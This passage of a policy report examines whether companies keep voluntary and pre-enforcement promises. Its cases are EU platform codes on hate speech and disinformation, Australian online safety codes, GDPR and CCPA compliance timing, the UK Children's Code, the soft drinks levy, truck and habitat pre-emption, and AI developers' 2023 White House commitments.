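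Some companies honour the opt-out signal selectively. Senator Ron Wyden complained to state attorneys general that many use flawed location data to decide whose opt-outs count. Since January 2026, California has required websites to confirm that they have honoured the signal. *GPC Opt Out* (Grigsby, 2026) found that many cookie banners give confusing confirmations, and that it is hard to tell whether the confusion is deliberate.

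## What do online platforms do under codes that may become law?

Online platforms have signed several codes that governments later backed with legal powers. The EU agreed codes with them on hate speech and disinformation, and in 2025 it tied both to the Digital Services Act (DSA), its main law on online platforms. In Australia, industry drafts codes on illegal and harmful material, and the regulator can enforce each code about six months after registering it. Platforms did best on a narrow promise that outsiders tested, though they seem to have done worse when no official test was under way. They dropped many of their broader promises shortly before auditors could check them.

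### The EU hate speech code

In May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube promised the European Commission that they would review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and remove posts that broke the law. Public incitement to violence or hatred against racial and religious groups was already a crime in EU countries, so the code mainly added a deadline. Eight more companies joined later.

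*The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (Michalon, 2025) describes how the Commission tested whether platforms kept their promise. For about six weeks at a time, non-profit groups reported posts they considered illegal, first as ordinary users. If the platform ignored a report, they tried again through a channel for trusted flaggers, which are organisations whose reports a platform prioritises. The Commission then published the results.

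| Results published | Notices reviewed within 24 hours | Reported posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| June 2017 | 51% | 59% |
| January 2018 | 82% | 70% |
| February 2019 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | 90% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 81% | 63% |
| November 2022 | 64% | 64% |
| April 2026 (new method) | 58% | 61% |

The platforms improved fastest in 2017, when they had two reasons to fear regulation. The EU's justice commissioner had warned in December 2016 that legislation might follow if they did not act faster. In June 2017, Germany passed a law that threatened fines of up to €50 million for platforms that handled such complaints badly. A company that hired moderators and built tools for Germany could use some of them elsewhere, so the code probably does not account for all of the improvement.

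The European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2020) reported that the code "continues to deliver positive results", but performance then fell. In 2022, Twitter reviewed 54 percent of notices within a day and Instagram 57 percent, according to the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022). Both still met their commitment under the code, which was to review a majority of notices within that time.

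One possible explanation is that the platforms had less to gain from good results once a law was certain. The EU's institutions agreed on the DSA in April 2022, in the middle of that year's test. But the DSA requires platforms to handle reports of illegal content promptly, so a company preparing for it had reason to speed up. TikTok reviewed 92 percent of notices within a day, up from 83 percent the year before.

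The groups that reported posts could be wrong about the law, so leaving a post online was not necessarily a failure. In 2022, Facebook left up 31 percent of the posts reported to it and disputed 15.5 percent of the notices, so disagreement could explain at most about half of the posts it left up.

### What test notices can and cannot prove

The tests showed that platforms could review reports quickly when they expected to be checked, but they are weaker evidence of how platforms treated everyone else. The Commission told companies roughly when each test would happen, and the groups believed that companies could also detect the unusual pattern of reports. One participant told Michalon that during the test "No one takes sick leave or goes on holidays". A Commission official conceded that companies probably knew about the tests but did not accept that this changed their behaviour. When Michalon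 asked the groups in 2019 and 2022 how accurately the results represented normal practice, the average score was about 2.7 out of 5 both times.

INACH, a network of groups that monitor online hate, ran unofficial tests with EU funding when the companies were not expecting them. Feijoo and Berecz (2021), in *INACH First Shadow Monitoring Report 2021*, compared 658 notices from one test with official results from the same five countries. Platforms reviewed 76 percent of the notices within a day, compared with 88 percent in the official test, and gave feedback on 46 percent, compared with 64 percent. Removal rates were similar, at 61 percent in the unofficial test and 63 percent in the official one. INACH (2022) also found similar removal rates in a smaller test the next year. The companies therefore seem to have answered faster during official tests, but the evidence that they removed more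 is weak.

The Commission held no official tests in 2023 or 2024 while it renegotiated the code, so the main tests in those years were INACH's. The table shows how many posts platforms removed after a report from an apparently ordinary user. The figures come from INACH's *Monitoring Report 2023* (2023), Berecz and Hofacker (2024) in *Monitoring Report 2024*, and INACH's *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026), which covers the groups' part of the official test in late 2025.

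| Platform | 2023, unofficial | 2024, unofficial | 2025, official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 29% | 37% | 60% |
| Instagram | 26% | 41% | 39% |
| TikTok | 53% | 50% | 62% |
| X (formerly Twitter) | 19% | 40% | 53% |
| YouTube | 12% | 10% | 27% |

YouTube had removed 90 percent of reported posts in the official test of 2022. That figure includes posts removed after a trusted flagger reported them, but this difference in method can't explain the whole drop. In 2023, YouTube removed 29 percent of the posts that trusted flaggers reported. If the groups had reported every rejected post again through the trusted flagger channel, and YouTube had removed 29 percent of those, its total would have risen only to about 38 percent.

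Four of the five platforms removed more when the official test returned. They may try harder when the Commission is watching, but the code had also become part of the DSA system in January 2025, so the largest platforms now faced annual audits of their promises. Three of the five had already improved between 2023 and 2024 without an official test. The groups taking part and the posts they chose to report also varied from year to year.

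The companies and the groups also disagreed about which notices should count. TikTok received 362 notices in the official test, of which 241 were valid, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026). By this count, TikTok removed 68 percent of posts reported through ordinary channels, compared with 62 percent by INACH's count. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) attributes many errors to groups using the wrong reporting channel. The Commission concluded that the platforms had kept their promise to review most notices within a day, although INACH saw no sign that YouTube had assessed 74 percent of the reports it received.

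Hebrew University's *Something Old, Something New* explains that the revised code lets the companies dispute notices and allows groups to be suspended if the companies dispute their notices too often. This protects the companies from careless notices, but it also gives them some influence over who tests them.

A platform can assess reports quickly and still leave most of the reported posts online. INACH's *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report* describes tests by digiQ, a Slovak group. TikTok typically assessed an ordinary user's report within half an hour but left nearly 80 percent of the posts online. Facebook typically took 41 days. When digiQ used the channels for expert organisations, platforms removed more than 85 percent of the illegal content.

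Results also varied widely between countries. In one set of unofficial tests that Michalon cites, platforms assessed 98 percent of reports from Estonia and 2 percent of those from Romania. In late 2025 they removed none of the Maltese-language posts that the groups reported, even when the groups supplied translations, a result that an EU average can hide.

Year-round testing is a partial solution. In January 2023, INACH and 21 groups began continuous monitoring with EU funding, and gathered between 1,700 and 7,200 cases per platform. Michalon concludes that most companies fell well short of their promises in 2023 and 2024. Spain's government also monitors platforms year-round. According to its Ministry of Inclusion, platforms removed 62 percent of the messages the government reported in December 2025, but only 14 percent within a day.

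*Racist comments, antisemitic videos, AI deepfakes* (Davies, 2026) similarly reports that Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles users' disputes with platforms under the DSA, found platforms systematically failing to enforce their own hate speech rules. Its cases probably overstate how often platforms get decisions wrong, because people appeal only when they are unhappy with a decision.

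### The EU disinformation code

The disinformation code contained much broader promises. Platforms and advertising associations signed the first version in 2018, but several reviews found it vague, with no measurable targets and no independent checks. A stronger version in 2022 had 44 commitments and 128 specific measures, ranging from cutting off advertising money for false stories to giving researchers data. The largest platforms had to report on their own progress every six months.

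*But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024) evaluates the first full set of reports, 859 pages that the companies published in early 2023. For each measure, two researchers graded the company's answer as poor (1), adequate (2) or good (3), and recorded whether required information was missing.

| Company | Measures with incomplete written answers | Measures with missing or unsuitable data | Average grade |
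|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 44% | 53% | 2.1 |
| Meta | 52% | 65% | 2.0 |
| TikTok | 43% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Microsoft | 54% | 59% | 1.9 |
| Twitter | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |

Some answers did not address the question. Asked how it taught users to judge information critically, Instagram described a campaign about privacy settings and screen time. Other answers were hard to believe. TikTok reported that fake accounts equalled 0.0067 percent of its monthly users, while Meta's estimate for its own platforms was around 5 percent, roughly 750 times as high. The companies did worst on support for researchers, with an average grade of 1.6. They did best on political advertising, with 2.2, but three of the five had opted out of most of those measures because they banned political adverts.

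These grades measure reporting, not conduct, and Mündges and Park did not systematically check whether the reports were accurate.

EFCSN (2024), a review by a network of European fact-checking organisations, was harsher. It concluded that most major platforms were far from doing what they had promised and that some misrepresented their policies in their reports. Fact-checkers had an interest in seeing the code enforced, because it committed platforms to working with them on financially sustainable terms. But the European Digital Media Observatory, which brings together researchers and fact-checkers, reached a similar conclusion about the first half of 2024. According to Agence Europe's *EDMO doubts whether major platforms are really committed to EU Code*, it found that most of the platforms were struggling to meet their fact-checking obligations.

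More data from platforms would not necessarily show how well they police misleading adverts. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that Meta reported removing more than 4.4 million adverts from Facebook and Instagram in the EU in the first half of 2024, about 170,000 of them for breaking its misinformation policy. Without an estimate of how many misleading adverts Meta missed, nobody can tell what share it removed.

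### X's exit and the cuts of 2025

Twitter withdrew from the disinformation code in May 2023 under its new owner, Elon Musk, about three months before the DSA's main duties began to apply to the largest platforms. It had stopped cooperating before then. Its report in early 2023 had many empty sections and text that seemed to come straight from its website.

X was still bound by the Digital Services Act after it left the code. In December 2023 the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, partly over its measures against information manipulation. Two years later it fined X €120 million for other breaches of the act, namely misleading verification badges, an inadequate archive of adverts and obstacles to researchers seeking data.

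The other large platforms stayed in the code but promised less. Under the DSA, independent auditors would check every year whether a company was keeping the promises it had signed. Companies could still choose which measures to sign, although one that refused a measure might have to show that its alternative worked as well. The Commission published the platforms' new lists of measures in January 2025, before the change took effect that July.

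Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compares these lists with those from 2022. The organisation is itself a signatory. The table adds up its counts across the eleven services, so a measure that a company signed for three services counts three times.

| Company | Measures signed, 2022 | Measures signed, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
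| Microsoft | 223 | 101 | −55% |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| Google | 216 | 155 | −28% |
| Meta | 292 | 253 | −13% |
| Total | 845 | 581 | −31% |

Platforms made the deepest cuts to promises that required work with outsiders. Measures to support fact-checkers fell by 64 percent and those to support researchers by 52 percent, while measures on running the code's website and task force barely changed. TikTok said it would keep some of its fact-checking promises only if similar services did the same, which is an example of the free-rider problem.

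Some of the companies' reasons were better than others. Google, Microsoft and TikTok said the measures on political adverts no longer applied because they did not allow such adverts. This is reasonable, but a ban needs enforcing, and Democracy Reporting International had found political actors evading TikTok's ban during the Romanian elections. All the platforms dropped a promise to help set up an independent body to vet researchers, a task that the DSA had largely given to national regulators. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, claimed that fact-checking measures were out of proportion to its risks, yet it rated election misinformation as a high risk in its own assessment.

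LinkedIn also cited "auditing challenges", which suggests that the coming audits influenced at least some of the cuts. The companies had known since 2022, from the code's preamble, that it was meant to gain legal weight, but they signed long lists while the audits were years away. Politics had also changed. Two weeks before the new lists appeared, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, and a new American administration hostile to European regulation was about to take office.

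The number of signatories is a poor measure of how well the code is working. QuotaClimat, a French group that campaigns on climate information, joined in October 2026 at the Commission's invitation (Torrente, 2026, *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA*). Such a group may help to monitor the platforms, but it can't replace the measures they dropped.

It is too early to say whether audits have improved conduct under either code. KPMG (2026) reports that audit results under the DSA as a whole are steadily improving, but that companies still struggle with content moderation and transparency reports. The audits cover many duties besides the codes, and a company that has dropped its hardest promises will find it easier to pass an audit of the rest.

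The Commission has continued to enforce the DSA, but with limited resources. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) described this enforcement as understaffed in early November. Later that month, EU DisinfoLab reported preliminary findings against TikTok's "For You" feed. The Commission has also pursued platforms over researchers' access to data, the area in which Mündges and Park gave the lowest grades. The duty in the Act still binds a company that abandons its voluntary promises to researchers.

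### Australia's registered codes

Australian companies know from the start that their codes will become enforceable. If the regulator, eSafety, decides that an industry draft lacks appropriate safeguards, it can write a binding standard instead of registering the draft. Either way, companies then have about six months to prepare, compared with the fixed one-year period that British firms had under the UK Children's Code.

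| Rules | Registered | Enforceable from |
|---|---|---|
| Five codes on illegal material | June 2023 | December 2023 |
| Search engine code on illegal material | September 2023 | March 2024 |
| Two standards written by eSafety | June 2024 | December 2024 |
| Three codes on pornography and other material unsuitable for children | June 2025 | December 2025 |
| Six more codes on such material | September 2025 | March 2026 |

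The full wait was longer than the six-month gaps. The first five codes became enforceable 20 months after eSafety requested drafts in April 2022, and the two standards took 32 months. The standards cover services such as private messaging and online file storage, for which eSafety had rejected the industry's drafts as too weak. Those services therefore had an extra year without enforceable rules, though the companies may not have intended this and risked getting stricter rules in the end.

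eSafety could see some of what companies were doing in the meantime. Separate legislation sets out basic safety expectations for online services. eSafety can't fine a company for failing to meet them, but it can demand a report on how the company is trying to, and can seek a penalty if the company does not answer.

The regulator sent its first demands in August 2022, while the industry was drafting its codes. The answers showed that Apple and Microsoft did not scan files stored on iCloud and OneDrive for known images of child sexual abuse. Scanning raises real privacy objections, particularly for encrypted services, but tools for it were already widely available, and Microsoft had helped develop the best-known one.

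eSafety sent a second round of demands to Twitter, Google, TikTok, Twitch and Discord in February 2023. Twitter reported that the share of child abuse material it detected without a user's report had fallen from 90 to 75 percent in the three months after Musk bought the company, but said the figure had since recovered. In October 2023, eSafety fined Twitter, by then renamed X, A$610,500 for missing or inadequate answers and formally warned Google for giving generic answers. X challenged the fine in court and lost.

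Some companies still could not or would not give basic figures. In an August 2025 report, eSafety said Apple and YouTube had not told it how many reports of child sexual abuse they received from users. The companies' answers covered roughly the second half of 2024, when the two standards were registered but not yet enforceable.

Some conduct can change quickly once a penalty is possible, as an early enforcement case shows. In September 2025, nine months after the relevant standard became enforceable, eSafety formally warned a British company whose "nudify" services used AI to create fake nude images, including of Australian schoolchildren. By November the company had blocked Australian users, a step it could have taken at any time. It had apparently done little to comply before the warning. But a company with that business is an extreme case, and a large platform can't solve its problems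 by leaving the country.

### Narrow promises and broad ones

The hate speech code's main advantage was that everyone could see when performance fell. The disinformation code's signatories had agreed to develop indicators of how much disinformation was circulating, but the working group had no workable proposal by its nine-month deadline. Researchers could grade the companies' reports but not determine whether the code had reduced disinformation.

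X left the disinformation code but stayed in the one on hate speech, which required less of it. Under the hate speech code, X had to review only half of the reports from known monitors within a day, and the posts in question were potentially illegal anyway. The disinformation code required long reports and continuing work with outsiders on content that was mostly lawful. Because the hate speech code dealt with potentially illegal posts, its better results may owe as much to the underlying criminal law as to the narrow promise or the outside tests.

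A narrow promise also encourages companies to do well only on what is measured. A platform could review every hate speech report within an hour, leave most of the posts online and still keep its main measurable promise. Australia's approach makes this harder because the regulator chooses the questions and can change them each time. Its weakness is that it still relies on the companies' own answers, although a false answer is riskier for them than an error in a voluntary report.

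How early a platform joined did not reliably predict its conduct, unlike in the American environmental programmes. Twitter and YouTube helped to launch the hate speech code in 2016, yet in 2023 they removed the smallest shares of posts reported by ordinary users. TikTok joined in 2020 and removed the largest share in each of the last three tests. It removed 80 percent of reported posts in its first official test (European Commission, 2021) and 60 percent a year later.

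## When the enforcement date is fixed, when do firms act?

When firms know the date enforcement begins, they tend to leave quick changes until the last few weeks. They start earlier if the work is slow and the consequences of missing the date are certain. If the law exempts whatever they finish beforehand, some firms rush to buy, build or clear as much as they can.

### Privacy policies before the GDPR

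The EU adopted the GDPR in spring 2016 and gave firms until 25 May 2018 to prepare. For *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (2018), Degeling, Utz and colleagues scanned the 500 most popular websites in each EU country, 6,759 in all, about once a month from January to October 2018. They used archived privacy policies to find out what the sites had done earlier.

Most sites made little visible use of the two years. More than 60 percent did not change their privacy policies in 2016 or 2017, and half updated them in the final month. The figures for the early years cover far fewer sites because the archive had gaps, but the surge in May 2018 is clear. Another 118 sites, which had not changed their policies since early 2016, updated them in the month after the deadline.

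The share of sites with a privacy policy rose from 79.6 percent in January to 84.5 percent at the end of May, and the share with a cookie notice rose from 46.1 to 62.1 percent. Between June and November, each share rose by only about one percentage point, although 931 of the 1,281 sites that had no policy in January still had none at the end of May.

A company that published its new policy late could still have spent the previous 18 months finding out what personal data it held. But tracking, which mattered more to visitors, barely changed. In January the average site used 3.5 outside tracking services, and Degeling and colleagues found no significant difference afterwards. Sites also continued to set about 5.4 cookies from other companies. Only 37 sites began to wait for visitors' consent before tracking them.

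*The Internet with Privacy Policies* (2021) shows that an automated scan that never accepts cookie banners won't load the trackers behind them, so tracking can seem to have fallen after the GDPR when it hasn't. This is a reason to doubt studies that report a large fall, but not the finding that tracking stayed the same, because the error would have made tracking look lower.

The contrast between policies and tracking fits the cost-of-waiting calculation described earlier. A website pays for a new policy once, but removing trackers may cost it advertising revenue every day.

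### Opt-out links in California

The California Consumer Privacy Act took effect on 1 January 2020, but the state could not enforce it until 1 July. The Act required businesses that sell personal data to put a "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" link on their homepages. In *(Un)clear and (In)conspicuous*, O'Connor, Siebel and colleagues (2020) checked the 500 most popular US websites in the first two weeks of enforcement and again about six months later.

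| | July 2020 | Early 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that said they sold data | 41.4% | 45.6% |
| Sites that said they did not | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Sites that did not say | 32.6% | 11.0% |
| Admitted sellers with an opt-out link on the homepage | 83.6% | 85.6% |

Most of the sites that admitted selling data therefore had a link by the time enforcement began. The study has no figures for January 2020, so it can't show whether they added the link when the law took effect or just before the state could punish them.

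Many other sites took a position only after enforcement began. Uncertainty about the rules may explain some of the delay, because the state's detailed regulations did not take effect until 14 August 2020. Most of the change came from sites that started saying they did not sell data. That was an easy way to comply if it was true, but some companies claimed that sharing data with advertising trackers was not a sale. O'Connor and colleagues say this claim contradicts the usual reading of the law.

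A company could meet the deadline and still keep most of the data it wanted to sell, because the opt-out links were often hard to use. Only 18 of the 500 sites offered the opt-out in a banner. Most put a link at the bottom of the page, and many then made people fill in a form or follow further instructions. In experiments with 4,357 Californians, people were significantly less likely to opt out when they saw only a link instead of a banner.

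Smaller sites probably did less, but this is hard to measure. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) cites a study by Van Nortwick and Wilson, who examined almost 500,000 websites and found opt-out links on only about 2 percent. Many of the sites without links may have been too small for the law to cover or may not have sold data.

An amended version of the law took effect in January 2023. *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time* (2024) found that more websites added opt-out links over the following months, before any agency would enforce the amendments. Sites also began to replace the old wording with "Do Not Sell or Share My Personal Information". This is evidence that some firms act before they face a penalty, at least when the change is as easy as rewording a link. Some of the sites that added links may only have been catching up with the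 original law, which the state could already enforce.

### The UK Children's Code

The UK Children's Code sets standards for online services that children are likely to use, such as high privacy settings by default. Companies had twelve months to prepare, until 2 September 2021. The largest platforms announced some of their best-known changes during that time. TikTok made the accounts of users under 16 private by default in January 2021. Instagram did the same for new users under 16 in late July, and in August Google said that YouTube would turn off autoplay for teenagers and make their uploads private by default.

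*Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (Wood, 2024) covers 128 changes to children's privacy and safety that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and early 2024. The companies announced 42 of these in 2021, about three times the average for the other years. Sixty-three of the changes altered what children got by default, and another 37 added tools such as parental controls, which few families use.

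Wood concludes that regulation drove many of these changes, based largely on when companies announced them and how well they matched what the rules required. The method is reasonable, but it can't separate the code's effect from that of other pressures. For example, the British government published a draft online safety law in May 2021, and a company might have wanted to influence that law as well as comply with the code. Wood notes that companies often make changes while a law is in progress, either to argue that they can regulate themselves or to shape what regulators will expect.

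The count is also an uncertain measure of how much companies did. It gives a new help page the same weight as making millions of accounts private, and it misses anything that companies did not announce. Wood asked 50 companies what they had changed, but only eight replied, and they gave limited information. Children and Screens' *UK Age-Appropriate Design Code Impact Assessment* counted 91 changes following the code across a different set of services, including Amazon, but it also relied on public announcements.

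The deadline did not bring full compliance. Four years after the code's window closed, the ICO was still running a two-year programme to improve industry's compliance, according to its *Children's code strategy interim impact review* (2025). Wood's second report, published in 2026, examined whether children were safer instead of whether platforms were changing (Internet Policy Review's *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*). It calls for companies to test products for child safety before launch (LSE's *More work needed for regulation to drive systemic change*).

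### The soft drinks levy

The British government announced a levy on sugary soft drinks on 16 March 2016 and began charging it on 6 April 2018. Manufacturers and importers pay 24p a litre on drinks with at least 8 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, 18p on those with 5 to 8 grams, and nothing below that. Fruit juice and milk-based drinks are exempt.

Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy*, used more than 200,000 observations of drinks on supermarket websites to measure the share over the 5-gram threshold. They estimated what would have happened without the levy by extending the trend from before the announcement. The table shows the difference from that trend in percentage points.

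| Drinks | Share over 5 g before the announcement | 50 days after the announcement | 50 days before the charge | 50 days after the charge began | February 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All drinks of the kinds covered | 51.7% | −0.1 | −19.5 | −30.7 | −33.8 |
| Well-known brands | 57.9% | −1.1 | −23.8 | −38.3 | −43.5 |
| Supermarkets' own brands | 34.8% | +2.5 | −11.5 | −12.2 | −9.4 |
| Exempt drinks | 68.1% | +0.6 | −5.8 | −6.9 | −7.9 |

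More than half of the eventual reduction had happened by 50 days before the tax took effect. Another third came in the 100 days around the start date. Supermarkets had made nearly all of their changes by February 2018, while the big brands left about a third of theirs until close to the start date. This may be because people who buy a well-known brand are more likely to notice and mind a change in taste.

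The slow start in 2016 isn't surprising, since the government did not confirm the rates until February 2017. The fall among exempt drinks suggests that something besides the levy was reducing sugar, or that the extended trend was slightly wrong. But even after subtracting that fall, the share of non-exempt drinks over the threshold was down by about 14 percentage points before the charge began and 26 points by February 2019.

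These figures give every product equal weight, regardless of how much it sold. But Scarborough and colleagues also cite a Public Health England analysis that weighted soft drinks by sales and found that their average sugar content fell by 29 percent between 2015 and 2018.

Some manufacturers would have cut sugar anyway. *Labelling changes in response to a tax on sugar-sweetened beverages* reports that Tesco and Asda announced plans to do so before they knew about the levy, but many other companies announced theirs only afterwards.

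### Why the levy worked before it began

Manufacturers could work out from the threshold how much sugar to remove. A company selling 10 million litres a year of a drink with 9 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres would owe £2.4 million a year. Cutting the sugar to 7 grams would reduce the bill to £1.8 million, and cutting it to 4.9 grams would eliminate it. Many companies seem to have reasoned this way, because Scarborough and colleagues found a cluster of drinks with between 4.5 and 5 grams after the levy began. The cluster also shows the weakness of a threshold, which gives companies no reason to cut more sugar once they are below it.

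A manufacturer had to pay the charge on each litre it sold, whether or not an inspector investigated. A website that ignored the GDPR could hope that no regulator would notice, and could dispute whether it had broken the law at all. Drinks companies were much less likely to escape the charge in these ways, because anyone could read the sugar content on the label.

Manufacturers also knew how to make low-sugar drinks, and two years was long enough to develop a recipe, test it on customers and replace the old stock. They had good reason to start early because they would have to pay as soon as they missed the date.

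Scarborough and colleagues cite a voluntary campaign in Austria that increased the number of drinks below its sugar threshold by 13 percent over seven years. The levy achieved far more in less time, though the comparison is rough because the campaign had a higher threshold and took place in a different market.

Soft drink manufacturers did not go back to their old recipes after the deadline. *The impact of the UK soft drink industry levy*, which followed one large supermarket's products until March 2020, found a jump in low-sugar drinks when the charge began and a gradual rise afterwards. After the GDPR deadline, by contrast, progress on privacy policies and cookie notices slowed sharply. The levy was charged on each litre of sugary drink sold, so manufacturers still had a reason to cut sugar after it began.

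### Buying trucks before the rules change

New emission standards usually apply only to new vehicles, so a trucking company can avoid them for years by buying a truck just before the standards take effect. *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation* (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2017) examines monthly US sales of the heaviest trucks from 1991 to 2015. It focuses on the EPA's 2007 standards, which sharply cut the soot and nitrogen oxides that new engines could emit.

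One study estimated that companies bought about 4,000 extra trucks a month in the seven months before the standards took effect, which it dates to July 2007, and about 4,700 fewer a month than expected in the seven months after. Sales averaged about 14,400 a month over the whole period. Companies seem to have brought forward purchases they would have made anyway.

Such purchases happen close to the date because the buyer's capital costs rise with each month the truck is bought early. If a truck costs $100,000 and the buyer's capital costs 10 percent a year, buying one month early costs about $830. The EPA expected the 2007 standards to add $3,230 to the price of a truck, which would justify buying up to about four months early. Manufacturers and industry analysts predicted surcharges of up to $10,000, which would justify buying a year early. Concern about the reliability of the new engines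 gave companies another reason to buy early.

Buying trucks early could increase or reduce pollution. Each truck that a company buys early is dirtier than one that meets the new standard, but it may replace an older, even dirtier truck sooner. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins did not measure which effect was larger.

The size of the rush is also uncertain. The paper's estimates ranged from about 2,200 to 7,400 extra trucks a month depending on how many months it included, partly because oil prices were rising quickly in 2007. It found no similarly strong pattern around the standards of 1998, 2002 and 2010, which were cheaper to meet and mostly relied on familiar technology. However, it cites a study by Lam and Bausell that found about 20 percent more truck production in the six months before the 2002 standards.

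The consultancy ERM (2022) found little evidence of early buying around any of four standards between 2004 and 2014, including the 2007 standards. However, it used data for cars and light trucks as well as heavy trucks. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins had rejected light vehicles as a comparison because oil prices and the economy affect their sales differently from those of heavy trucks. The evidence for early buying around the 2007 standards is therefore reasonable but not conclusive.

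Companies have no reason to rush to buy before a rule takes effect if the new product is better for them. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Environmental Group Says No Evidence of Truck Prebuys* quotes an estimate that a 2014 truck, built to new fuel-efficiency rules, used about 2,900 fewer gallons of fuel a year than its predecessors. With those savings, a buyer would soon recover an extra $6,000 on the price and might prefer to wait for the new model. But some fleets told Heavy Duty Trucking that they were already buying trucks early, ahead of the 2027 emission standards.

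### Clearing land before protection arrives

Landowners can permanently avoid a conservation rule by destroying the habitat it would protect. The red-cockaded woodpecker, an endangered American bird, nests in old pine trees. Under the rules of the 1980s, a landowner with a colony in their forest had to protect between 60 and 300 acres, which cost roughly $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber. A landowner without woodpeckers could legally cut the trees before any arrived.

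Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, tested whether landowners cut trees to avoid the Act's rules, using 1,199 forest plots in North Carolina surveyed in 1984 and 1990. They estimated that a 50-year-old stand had a 44.1 percent chance of being harvested over those years if there were no colonies within 15 miles, and a 50.9 percent chance where colonies were common. They calculated that landowners had cleared about 5,000 to 15,000 acres to avoid the rules, enough for 25 to 76 colonies in ideal conditions.

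The woodpecker case had no fixed date, because the restrictions began whenever a bird moved in. It still shows how owners behave when they can escape a rule by acting first. The evidence is only moderately strong. The link was not statistically significant for colonies within five miles, where the threat should have been greatest, although some of those plots may already have been under restrictions. Colonies were also concentrated in the Sandhills, so other features of that region could explain part of the difference.

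A later paper, Lueck and Michael (2004), found little evidence of early cutting in the 1990s. By then the government had reduced the area that landowners had to protect, and from 1995 it offered them a guarantee against further restrictions if they looked after the birds they already had. Early cutting seems to have declined once having woodpeckers on their land cost owners less, as one would expect if owners had been cutting early to avoid that cost.

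A proposed rule can prompt a rush to act before it becomes law. After North Carolina proposed stricter limits on draining wetlands in 1999, landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual annual amount in a few months, according to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite. In 2006, landowners in Boiling Spring Lakes cut down mature pines after the government announced that it was mapping woodpecker habitat (*Woodpecker Massacre*, Reason, 2006).

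These cases may be unusual. Frank, Auffhammer and colleagues found in *The Cost of Species Protection* (2025) that the Endangered Species Act probably had only minor effects on land markets overall, so most landowners may have little reason to clear their land. The rules also changed after these studies, when the US government in 2026 removed the definition of "harm" that had made it illegal to destroy an endangered species' habitat, according to Stanford University's *Endangered Species Act ‘harm’ rule, explained* (2026).

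### Early, late or in a rush

Firms have a reason to rush when a law treats what they finish before the date more leniently than what they do afterwards. A truck built to the old standard could stay on the road after 2007, and nobody could quickly replace a 70-year-old pine once it was cut. The GDPR gave companies much less reason to rush, because it also covered data they already held. A drinks company could at most have stockpiled some sugary drinks.

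Without such an advantage, when firms act depends mainly on how long the work takes and what it costs to finish early. A website operator can publish a new policy in a day, so it loses little by waiting until the last month. The same is true of many documents, including the training-data summaries that EU law requires from AI developers. Developing a new recipe takes much longer, so a manufacturer that starts in the last month will miss the deadline.

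The chance of a penalty affects whether firms make a costly change at all. Websites had two years to reduce tracking, but they mostly didn't, though they added notices about it. Drinks companies made a more difficult change because they were certain to pay if they didn't. Even with a longer window, few websites would probably have given up advertising revenue if they doubted that a regulator would ever check.

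Governments can influence when firms act through the way they design a rule. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins suggest phasing in a standard or rewarding firms that comply early, so that buyers don't face a sudden price jump. A legislature could also apply a rule to anything firms build or clear after its announcement. A regulator could set an earlier deadline for the slowest part of the work, such as listing all the personal data a company holds, to keep firms from leaving everything until the end.

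## Did AI developers keep the promises they made to governments?

By the end of 2024, the largest AI developers had published evidence that they had kept about three quarters of the promises they made to the White House in 2023, while most other signatories had published evidence for less than half. Ten of the 16 companies that promised in 2024 to publish a safety framework have done so, but many of the frameworks are too vague for anyone to predict what the company would do in an emergency. California made such frameworks compulsory in January 2026, which gave companies' promises legal force but doesn't seem to have led more companies to publish one.

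### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, which were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The window had no enforcement date because no such regulations existed. In June 2026, a federal framework was still only a goal, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

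Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 76 percent of the answers. Many disagreements arose because the commitments were ambiguous. Companies met an average of 52 percent of the criteria (53 percent in another version of the paper). Scores ranged from 13 percent for Apple to 83 percent for OpenAI.

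| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models | 64% |
| Researching risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% |
| Testing models for dangerous behaviour | 35% |
| Using AI to address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% |

The paper also gives an average of 22.9 percent for protecting model weights. That figure includes full marks for Palantir, although the text says no company received full marks. Without Palantir's points, the average is 17 percent, which is probably the correct figure.

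The top score is also inflated because companies that made no audio or image models, such as Anthropic, received full credit for marking the output of such models. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84 percent.

Companies did best where they had commercial reasons to act. All 16 described what their models could do, which helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every type of risk named in the commitments, and only they had agreements to share non-public information with the US government's AI Safety Institute. The ski resorts and chemical companies similarly did the easy parts of their agreements.

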